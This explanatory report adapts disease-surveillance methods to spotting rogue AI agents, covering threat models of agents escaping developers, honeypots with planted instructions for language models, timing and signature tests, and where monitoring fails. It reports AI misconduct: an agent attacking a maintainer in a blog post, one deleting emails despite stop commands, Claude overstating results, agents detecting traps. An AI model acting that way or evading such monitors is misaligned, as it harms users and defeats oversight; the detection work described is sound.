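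Evidence can also rule out a sighting. In another hijacking of exposed models, Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* treats repeated retry commands as a sign that a person may have been steering. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a clearer example, in which criminals used AI to target an estimated 62 organizations. Although this was a serious crime, it was not a case of a rogue agent because the criminals approved the AI's work.

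For the third sighting, suppose an anonymous social-media account posts a screenshot of an agent that has supposedly paid for its own server for three weeks. Nobody can check a screenshot, so the claim would not reach the suspected tier. Analysts should still record it as an unverified report and ask for a server address or a cryptocurrency wallet, which a cloud company or an exchange could use to look for a human customer. If analysts counted such posts as cases, anyone could inflate the total by writing more of them.

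### Too wide or too narrow

A wide definition of rogue agents would mostly cover criminals' tools, which analysts would spend their time ruling out. A narrow one could miss real cases, as China's did in Wuhan. If an agency counted only cases that an operator had confirmed, it would find agents whose operators cooperate, such as OpenAI's, and miss every self-sustaining agent whose operator had vanished. People relying on the count might then conclude that such agents did not exist.

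Publishing each tier separately would reduce both problems, since readers could tell a rise in suspected cases from a rise in confirmed ones. When an agency changes its definition, it should also keep reporting the count under the old definition for a while, as WHO did in February 2020. Cases found by searching old records need similar care, because a chart by date of discovery can show them as a sudden cluster. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for example, found three break-ins at once, the earliest from April.

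### Definitions based on harm

Existing definitions of an AI incident are mostly based on whether anyone suffered harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harm (incidents, serious incidents and disasters) from potential harm (hazards and serious hazards). beSpacific quotes its definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or disaster, as quoted in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

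The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, also includes alleged harms and near misses, so an event can enter it before anyone has proved what happened. Two researchers who had worked on the database helped draft the OECD's terms, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. Unlike the medical tiers, which grade how sure investigators are that an event happened, the OECD's categories grade how bad it is or could become.

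Applied to the same events, the two approaches give quite different answers.

| Event | Illustrative definition | OECD terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Confirmed case | Incident |
| Cryptomining agent, as seen by the honeypot | Not a case | Hazard |
| Data theft with human-approved AI | Not a case | Incident |
| Self-sustaining agent that pays its bills with honest work (hypothetical) | A case, once investigators have the evidence | Hazard at most |

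Harm-based definitions suit regulators who want to know whom AI has hurt, but they are poor for finding a self-sustaining agent early, because such an agent could run for months before it harmed anyone. If a cloud company noticed one but had to report only harmful incidents, it could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

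## Collecting signals without waiting for reports

Even a good case definition achieves little if nobody files a report. A cloud company may keep quiet about a strange customer, and a self-sustaining agent has no operator who could report it. Health agencies, which miss people who fall ill but never see a doctor, partly make up for this by monitoring emergency-room records and sewage, which exist whether or not anyone files a report. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind AI's capabilities. Collecting similar data on AI agents could narrow that gap.

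### Syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance means watching for unusual numbers of symptoms or other early signs before any diagnosis. A system that uses emergency rooms typically works like this:

1. **Collect.** Hospitals send the health department a short record of each visit, with the patient's age, home district and main complaint.
2. **Group.** Software sorts the complaints into syndromes. "Throwing up" and "stomach flu" both go under gastrointestinal illness.
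3. **Compare.** The software compares each day's count with a baseline, the number to expect for that season and day of the week.
4. **Investigate.** If the count is well above the baseline, an epidemiologist reads the records, calls the hospitals and may ask doctors to take samples.

Suppose a city normally has 40 visits for gastrointestinal complaints on a Monday in March, but one Monday it has 70. The cause could be contaminated water, contaminated restaurant food or a change in how a hospital records complaints, and only an investigator can find out which. A rise in sales of diarrhea medicine is a similar signal that also reflects people who treat themselves at home, although a discount can raise sales too. One US national laboratory has software that looks for rising baselines and unusual symptoms in medical records, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Introduction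 of Pathogens into Humans* (2026).

For rogue agents, the symptoms could be abuse complaints, unexplained computing bills and security alarms, which companies already record. But these records often lack the detail needed to spot rogue agents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a practitioner who said security teams don't note whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. Another interviewee described years of attempts to flag odd server behavior automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that". A health department has an easier job because a whole city's health complaints vary proportionally less from day to day than one hospital's. Companies might get steadier baselines by pooling their counts.

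### Wastewater surveillance

People infected with some viruses shed them in feces, often before they feel ill. About half of people infected with the COVID-19 virus do so, including some without symptoms, according to estimates in *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning*. At a treatment plant, an automatic sampler typically draws a little sewage at intervals over 24 hours and mixes it in one container. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and measures how much of it comes from the virus.

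The raw concentration can mislead, because rain dilutes sewage. Laboratories therefore often calculate a daily load per person:

load per person = concentration × daily flow ÷ population

For example, 50,000 virus copies per liter in a flow of 40 million liters from 100,000 people comes to 20 million copies per person. If rain doubles the flow, the concentration halves but the load stays the same. Some laboratories instead compare the virus with a marker of human waste, such as crAssphage, a virus that infects gut bacteria. *Hospital wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 identifies intra-hospital dynamics of viral transmission* found no benefit from this correction within a single hospital.

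The warning time from sewage varies widely. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* reports that sewage in a city of one million people gave five days' warning of COVID-19 diagnoses and nine or ten days' warning of influenza, but none of RSV. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* found that peaks in sewage came an average of 5.2 days before peaks in reported cases. According to *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, sewage in the Canadian cities of Ottawa and Hamilton gave 5 to 10 days' warning of diagnoses before mass vaccination and none afterwards.

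At a school campus with 600 students in New York State, sewage testing gave a lead of only one day. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* concludes that this was too short to warn the school before an infected student passed the virus on. The researchers counted that day from when they collected the sample, so delivery and laboratory work could easily take up all of it. The lead is the time between shedding and diagnosis, so it shrinks when people get tested quickly, and sewage testing is most useful where few people get tested.

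The choice of laboratory test also affects how well wastewater predicts cases. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* measured two genes of the same virus. One had its strongest link with cases reported ten days later, while the other had no significant link at most delays. Published estimates of wastewater's lead time range from about 1 to 28 days.

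Sewage testing has no single detection limit in infections per thousand people, because the limit depends on shedding, dilution and the laboratory's method. The signal can be faint. In Warsaw in October 2024, laboratory staff divided one sewage sample among six flasks of cells, and type 2 poliovirus grew in only one, according to *Detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 from sewage samples*. With fewer flasks, they might well have missed it.

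### The polio detections of 2022

Sewage testing suits polio because well under 1% of infected people become paralyzed, so the virus can spread widely before a doctor sees a case. Canada counts cases of sudden paralysis in children, but *Sporadic detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 using next-generation sequencing* notes that this system cannot detect silent spread. Sewage collected in Canada in August 2022 contained the virus.

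In New York, though, laboratories tested sewage for polio only after doctors had identified the disease in an unvaccinated adult in Rockland County in June 2022. They also tested older samples, and those in Ryerson, Lang and colleagues' *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (2022) date back to March 9. *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023* reports that the virus had arrived in New York twice and that one of the two strains had spread through several counties. Connecticut, New Jersey, Michigan and Illinois found no poliovirus. According to the study, the value of routine sewage testing for polio outside an outbreak is unclear.

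London's sewage also contained poliovirus in 2022, as Kamran, Salman and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 amid the burden of infectious diseases*. No one in the city had developed paralysis, but officials offered children there aged one to nine an extra vaccine dose, without needing to know who was infected.

### Possible equivalents of a sewer

Sewers are useful for disease surveillance because nearly everyone in a city has to use them and a pooled sample identifies nobody. An equivalent for AI agents would be a channel that every agent must use and can reveal a problem without exposing individual users. Four channels come closest, but each could be avoided by some agents.

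| Channel | Who can see it | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to inference providers | The providers, and in part network operators | Those running a model on their own or captured machines |
| Cloud billing | Cloud and payment companies | Those using stolen computing power |
| Domain and certificate records | Largely public | Those that set up no website or named server |
| Transcripts that users share online | Anyone | Those with no user who notices and posts |

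Rogue agents would be hard to spot in billing records even if they paid. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million output tokens (word fragments) a day, costing about $75, which would not stand out among business customers. Stolen computing can still show up on the victim's bill, as it would for the owners of the hijacked models in the cryptomining case.

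Domain records show which internet names have pointed to which addresses, and certificate logs list the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. A website set up by an agent would usually appear in both, along with enormous numbers of ordinary sites. To pick out the agents' sites, investigators could look for habits, such as a preference for certain names or cloud companies. There is little evidence so far that agents have such habits, and one of the paper's examples is a single anecdote about misplaced emojis in system checks.

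All four channels also lack an equivalent of the laboratory test. A laboratory can identify poliovirus by its known genetic sequence, but a rogue agent's request to a model can look exactly like a legitimate one, so investigators would need behavioral signatures to distinguish them.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told the National Academies workshop that disease detection systems can sample high-risk areas more heavily, while measuring the total burden of a disease requires a representative sample. Monitors of AI agents could similarly concentrate on companies that rent out powerful processors without checking who their customers are, but they could not then use the results to estimate how many rogue agents exist.

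### The Arcadia Impact paper

The most detailed survey of such traces is the June 2026 paper by Bollinger and colleagues, written for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. Over twelve weeks they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 people working in fields such as AI security, cyber defense and human-rights investigation.

The paper uses two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money, much like a self-sustaining agent. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its systems, and the agent gradually departs from what the institution wants. Bollinger and colleagues favor spending more on detecting the second threat for now, because models already have the abilities it requires.

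They list 12 observable traces and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of troubling behavior that users share | High | High |
| Output far beyond what the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
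| Unexpected connections or copying between machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security of the companies that supply agents | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up servers and websites | Medium | Medium |
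| Unusual decision-making | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgments. When the paper appeared, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had tested them against a real loss of control. Of the five high-value traces, network traffic and copying between machines are the most relevant to a self-sustaining agent, because such an agent may have no user to read its output.

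What outsiders can see also depends on how someone deploys the agent. The paper distinguishes four types:

- **Cloud-hosted.** An organization runs the agent in its own governed cloud environment. Outsiders see almost nothing unless somebody exposes a log or a dashboard by mistake.
- **Embedded in a product.** A software vendor runs the agent for many clients. Only the vendor sees activity across all of them.
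- **Hybrid.** The harness runs on a local machine and sends its requests to a hosted model. Those connections are visible in principle.
- **Fully local.** The harness and the model both run on the operator's hardware. The paper puts the external traces at "close to zero".

### Inference providers as a detection point

Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to inference providers the most reliable structural detection point available. They reason that the most capable models need expensive clusters of processors, which few companies own, so an agent that relies on such a model must keep contacting one of those companies. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Another thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people.

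The paper is also too optimistic in presenting this kind of monitoring as possible without the cooperation of AI companies or security agencies. A network operator sees only that a machine contacted a provider, when, and roughly how much data it sent. A lot of legitimate software does the same, so, as the paper concedes, volume alone is not a reliable signal. The provider is in a much better position to spot a rogue agent because it can also see the account, the payment and, unless the customer has opted out of logging, the requests themselves.

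Even an inference provider can overlook signals in its own data. In July, OpenAI was in effect its own inference provider and had the agents' full reasoning on its machines, but it took weeks to recognize what the agents were doing.

The claim fails for agents that run open-weight models on their own machines, because they send no requests to an inference provider. The laboratory worm worked this way on the processors it captured, and the models that Zhou and Freeman tested on household hardware would not need a provider either. Such agents are like houses with septic tanks, whose waste never reaches the town sewage that a laboratory tests. Households rarely install septic tanks to avoid surveillance, though, whereas someone releasing an agent might choose a local model for that reason.

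Several of the paper's interviewees doubted that local agents were a near-term threat. One said that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". He added that rising memory prices would push advanced AI further toward the big cloud companies. This is a reasonable defense of the claim for the strongest agents. An agent running a large open-weight model would still need a rack of powerful processors, and if it rented them, the cloud company could notice even though no inference provider would. The replication experiments suggest that the defense is weaker for small models, which can already spread between poorly protected machines.

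Monitoring by inference providers would be worthwhile because relatively few companies would have to take part. It should be paired with monitoring by the companies that rent out processors. Even if both found nothing, agents could still be running on captured or privately owned machines. The people those agents attack or do business with may be the only witnesses.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

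The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already monitors transcripts that users share online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe it in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, in which a system hides something or acts against its user's wishes, but not necessarily both.

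The Observatory's software collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. These are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

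A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and behavior that was probably not an ordinary error. About 0.5% of posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

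Nearly three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest qualifying score, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded them. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed slightly more closely with the consensus of two human reviewers (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). The researchers had picked it as the best of nine models on those same posts, which probably inflates its score a little.

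In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released its instructions, which had not called for the attack. In another incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Both agents would fit the definition of a rogue agent, but the 698 incidents are not a count of rogue agents, because they also include assistants that merely lied about having finished a task.

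Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growth in online discussion alone does not explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say it could reflect wider use of agents, more capable models or changes in what people report. They don't know how many interactions went well, so they cannot calculate an incident rate.

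The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The Observatory's paper had already reported 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12. Unless its method changed in between, incidents returned to their early spring level in July after a lower count in June, and July was not a record, despite the headline of an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

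Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's posts came from software developers. An incident enters the data only if someone notices it and posts about it on X. The Observatory is therefore closer to event-based surveillance, which picks up possible outbreaks from news and rumors, than to sewage testing. It has documented many incidents that conventional databases missed, but it would probably miss a self-sustaining agent with no user, unless a victim recognized the agent and posted about it.

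### The privacy cost

Sewage mixes many people's waste, which protects their privacy, but the protection weakens as the group gets smaller. A sample from a city of a million reveals nothing about any one resident, but one from a hospital wing or a nursing home could be traced to a handful of people. A city could also use a system built to track disease for other purposes, such as testing for illegal drugs.

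The Observatory uses posts that people chose to make public. It removes usernames and account numbers before anyone reviews the posts, and uses only language models that do not retain them for training. However, its paper links to the original posts, so readers can easily find out who wrote them. The Observatory also collected almost 5,000 posts for every incident it counted, most of them by people who had not reported such an incident.

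Monitoring by inference providers would intrude much further, because people's requests can contain medical questions, trade secrets and private letters. Providers could limit the intrusion by starting with totals. For example, they could publish how many accounts ran around the clock for weeks with no sign of a person, and withhold figures small enough to identify a customer. Staff would read requests only from accounts that met written criteria, and an outside auditor could check that they did so.

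Anonymous totals would not be enough to stop a rogue agent, however. Health officials in London could respond to poliovirus by offering vaccine to every child in an age group, but an AI provider has to find the agent's account and close it. Anonymous monitoring could at best show that a search was needed, and the search would expose the activity of some innocent customers. Heavy monitoring might also drive privacy-minded customers to local models, where any rogue agent among them would be harder to detect.

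## Telling autonomous agents from bots run by people

Most automated activity on the internet comes from software doing what its owner wants. Anyone searching it for rogue agents has to answer three separate questions:

- **Automation.** Is software carrying out the activity, or is a person at the keyboard?
- **Model decisions.** Does a language model choose the next step, or does a fixed script?
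- **Direction.** Is a person choosing the targets, approving steps or otherwise steering?

A script that guesses passwords all night is automated but uses no AI model. A criminal's AI tool that waits for approval before each step uses a model, but a person directs it. In the July attack on Hugging Face, models made the decisions, and nobody was directing them toward the company.

Speed is good evidence of automation but of little else. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion in which AWS, Amazon's cloud service, received 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. That is one request every 2.5 milliseconds, too fast for a person to type or for a language model to consider each request separately, so ordinary code must have sent the batch. The timing doesn't show whether a model wrote that code or whether a person started the model.

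In December 2026 AWS reported that one of its decoy servers had caught an AI agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent made 94 moves in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Within 348 milliseconds of reading a list of tools, it also picked the one that handed over cloud credentials. Choosing well from an unfamiliar list suggests a model, although a script that searches for the word "credentials" could do the same. Faisal's article and *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) both describe the agent as working almost without human help, but the decoy's record of its moves cannot establish who launched it or what they asked it to do.

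Experts can therefore disagree about whether a person directed a particular attack. In November 2025 an intruder gained administrator control of a company's cloud account within minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026) called the attack AI-assisted in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. Desai (2026) called it autonomous in *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits*, published the same day.

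### Honeypots for language models

The best-known attempt to tell language models from scripts began in 2024, when Reworr and Volkov ran deliberately vulnerable servers for Palisade (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). They planted messages in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. The messages addressed a language model directly and asked it to do something unrelated to hacking, such as enter a particular command or name the first US president.

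A script would normally ignore such a message, but a curious person might comply, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. In their own tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. They labeled a visitor a potential AI agent if it obeyed the message, and a confirmed one if it also answered quickly. Both tests are necessary because most ordinary bots also reply in under 1.7 seconds.

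In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential agents. One of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. An early tally in *Hunting for AI hackers* listed seven visitors that passed only the text test and one that passed both tests. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

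These numbers are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now. The servers imitated one kind of remote-login service, which an agent with a specific target would have no reason to visit. The cutoff also came from tests of a 2024 model, and a newer model that reasons at length before acting could easily be slow enough to be mistaken for a person.

*Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) introduced Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites, in September. Drosera hides a written request in each page and scores visitors separately for automation, control by a language model, and hostility. Fast or regular traffic raises only the automation score. The model score rises only if a visitor acts on the request or identifies itself as a model. The project's website calls obeying the request "proof", which is a little strong, because a person could read the page's source code and write a script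 that complies. Drosera has no score for whether a person set the visitor's task.

Developers increasingly train models to ignore planted instructions, so traps that rely on them catch a smaller share of agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with decoys that make an agent reveal something about itself to get what it is looking for. One decoy releases credentials only after the agent submits a written record of a change. Models word such records differently, so the decoy compares the text with samples from known models. It also observes how the harness handles delays and hidden passwords. The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

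A real attacker might use a model outside the 15, and knowing the model would not reveal who was directing it, since a popular model has many users. The result could still help connect sightings if the same unusual pairing of model and harness kept appearing.

An agent may also recognize the trap. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Decoys still work on some current models. In tests by the security company Tracebit (2026), an agent running OpenAI's Astra spent 81 minutes on a network full of decoys and misleading documents, compared with 9 minutes on the same task without them. It reached fewer than half as many of its objectives on the network with decoys.

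The forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes baiting self-sustaining agents in particular, for example with computers for rent that require no identity checks. Criminals want those too, so a rental would be weak evidence of a rogue agent. Commenters pointed out that future models may learn from their training data about any trap described in public.

Symantec's honeypot in the cryptomining case revealed more than any of these about how the attack was directed, because it imitated a model and so received the attackers' instructions. A decoy that imitates a server usually receives only commands. Reworr and Volkov tried to get visitors to reveal their instructions, but the attempt failed in the one fast session they describe in detail.

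### Timing on Moltbook

Researchers could test whether timing separates autonomous agents from bots run by people on a large set of accounts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes them at set intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. People can also prompt their agents to post at any time. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let people post as any agent.

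Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on schedule from those that people prompted. For each account, Li calculated how much the gaps between posts varied:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. The other 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify. Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines, such as agents founding a religion or threatening humanity, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous account.

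The weak point of Li's method is its assumption that irregular posting means a person was involved. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and nobody touches it. It posts the first five times it wakes, then finds nothing worth posting for 28 hours, then posts again. Its score is about 1.1, so the method would class it as human-influenced. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other innocent causes, including replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent may use the site, and a laptop that shuts down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes, but had to restart some sessions by hand and occasionally changed the frequency.

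*Form Without Function* (2026) interprets irregular timing in the opposite way from Li. Of the 100 most active agents it examined, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes, which the paper treats as a strong sign of automation. The two results are not directly comparable, because Li used only posts and *Form Without Function* also counted comments. Still, for accounts this active, such short gaps are stronger evidence of automation than irregular timing is of human involvement.

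Regular posting is also an unreliable sign of an autonomous agent, since a scheduled script with no model would post perfectly regularly. Moltbook's standard settings called for agents to wait at least four hours between visits, which allows about six visits a day. The accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, so many of them were probably on some other schedule.

Li had no accounts whose status was known, and relied mainly on a shutdown of the site to check the method. When Moltbook reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, which Li takes as confirmation that people were running them. But Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed before the people returned. The site had also cancelled every agent's login, so no agent could post again until its owner stepped in. The order of return therefore mostly reflects how quickly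 owners noticed, so the check only weakly supports the method.

Comparing timing across several accounts can be more informative. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, and when they commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean there were several operators.

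Even a correct "autonomous" label would mean only that nobody had prompted the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts spam on schedule for months may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

### What the Arcadia interviewees thought

Three of the experts interviewed for the Arcadia paper assessed behaviors that might identify autonomous AI, and all three doubted that timing would be a reliable sign. One recalled that attackers began randomizing their timing once defenders looked for machine regularity, and that defenders then began looking for the randomizing software. Another expected a rogue agent to work during office hours. The third thought an agent might not need to disguise its timing, because without a deadline it could work through a long task at an ordinary pace.

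They were more divided about how an agent makes decisions. One said that individual steps in AI-driven attacks have so far looked much like those in attacks directed by people. Differences might appear across an attack as a whole. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or tools from one another, while an agent could do everything itself and leave no trace in criminal markets. An agent might also do things that make little sense for a human attacker, such as submitting fabricated research to an open-source project.

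All three considered an agent's output the best evidence, and Bollinger and colleagues describe two signs to look for. The first is doing far more than the task needs. For example, an agent hiding malicious code might disguise the entire program, while a person might disguise one function. The second is great skill applied to a trivial goal.

Excessive behavior and high skill are plausible signs of an autonomous agent, but neither is good evidence that nobody is in charge. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Its response was excessive, but an engineer had assigned it a routine task. Skill is also becoming a weaker clue because capable models are getting cheaper, and a petty criminal can now rent expertise that once required a government.

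An observer also has to know the goal to recognize a mismatch. Hugging Face misjudged the July agents' goal, so it could not have recognized how trivial that goal was.

### Agent identifiers and signed requests

The simplest way to learn whether a visitor is an agent is for its operator to declare it. Web software usually sends a short line of text naming itself, but anyone can copy that line. A signed request is much harder to forge. The process has four steps:

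1. The operator creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including the name of the site and the time.
3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that someone with the secret key sent the request recently and that nobody altered the signed parts.

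In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests. The web-infrastructure company Cloudflare has promoted a version for bots called Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests.

Signatures help surveillance because a site that receives a strange signed request knows whom to contact. They also let monitors set aside much of the legitimate agent traffic. But a valid signature doesn't show that the operator approves of what the agent is doing. An agent that goes rogue while still running in its operator's harness could keep signing its requests, and someone who stole the key could sign requests too.

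A missing signature proves even less, because ordinary browsers and older bots don't sign, and a self-sustaining agent would have little reason to. People can also pose as agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published emails that appeared to come from AI agents. A reader asked how autonomous the senders were and suspected that some such cases were people pretending.

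### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, making several requests per second at its peak.

People chose the targets and stepped in at an estimated four to six important points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. Claude sometimes overstated its results and claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its findings.

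The campaign was automated and a model made most of the small decisions, but people directed the campaign throughout, so it would not count as a case under the illustrative definition. The 80% to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, and a person can still be in charge while doing only a tenth of it.

Anthropic could see this division of labor because it ran the model and had the attackers' requests. In the victims' records, the activity would have looked fast and competent, and much the same whether or not a person approved the main steps. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators would probably have had to seize those machines to learn how involved people were.

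### What combined evidence could establish

Each method can mistake something else for an autonomous agent, and each can miss a real one.

| Method | What it could wrongly flag | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | People who play along, scripts written to comply | Models that ignore the text or recognize the trap |
| Fast replies | Ordinary bots | Models that reason slowly, agents that wait on purpose |
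| Regular timing | Scheduled scripts | Agents that skip sessions or imitate people |
| Excessive work or skill | Agents following a person's ambitious instructions | Agents that do only what they need to |
| Writing style | People pasting a model's text | Unfamiliar models, agents that write little |
| Missing signature | People, older software | Rogue agents that still have their operator's key |

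Combining methods helps most when their mistakes have different causes. A visitor that obeys planted text within a second is unlikely to be a script or an unaided person. A third sign of automation would add little, because a criminal's AI tool would show it too.

Text that agents leave in public can be strong evidence that models are making the decisions. From late May to early July 2026, agents taking a timed OpenAI test used an old German wiki for software developers as a message board. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructed the episode from 14,591 saved edits and the wiki's own server log. The agents wrote about their tasks and deadlines, so there was little doubt that models were involved. Of the 7,254 names active in the log, 2,578 never saved an edit or opened a page for editing, so a search of the text alone would have missed them.

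Volunteers then searched other sites for the agents' odd names and recurring phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but could not tell who was running most of the agents. OpenAI's acknowledgment identified the operator of the agents on the German wiki. Outsiders still don't have those agents' original instructions, which would help show whether anyone had told them to coordinate there.

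Without the operator's records, the best way to test whether a person is directing the activity may be to check whether it continues after the suspected operator loses access, as in the cryptomining case. Even if it does, a scheduled script or an accomplice could be responsible. Investigators could rule out a script by checking whether the activity responds sensibly to new situations, such as a fresh decoy or a changed password. They could look for an accomplice in login and payment records. A system that kept adapting and paying its bills for weeks, with no person in any of those records, would be a strong candidate for a self-sustaining agent.

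## Setting alert thresholds against false alarms

Monitoring produces numbers, such as the daily count of abuse complaints, and someone has to decide how high a number must be to prompt an investigation. A low threshold catches problems early but raises many false alarms, while a high one misses small or slow problems. Health agencies have studied this choice for decades. Their algorithms work on any series of counts, so a cloud company could run them on counts of unexplained bills or security alarms.

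### Three outbreak-detection methods

The simplest approach compares today's count with the past few days. CDC has used a family of such methods, the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), since 2001. Its C1 method uses the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − 7-day mean) ÷ 7-day standard deviation

The software raises an alarm if C1 exceeds 3. Suppose a city's emergency rooms recorded 38, 42, 40, 37, 43, 41 and 39 stomach complaints over the past week. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so 47 or more complaints today would set off an alarm.

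An outbreak that builds over several days raises the baseline, which makes the outbreak harder to detect. The C2 method reduces this problem by leaving a two-day gap between the baseline and today. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on each of the last three days and raises an alarm if the total is more than 2.

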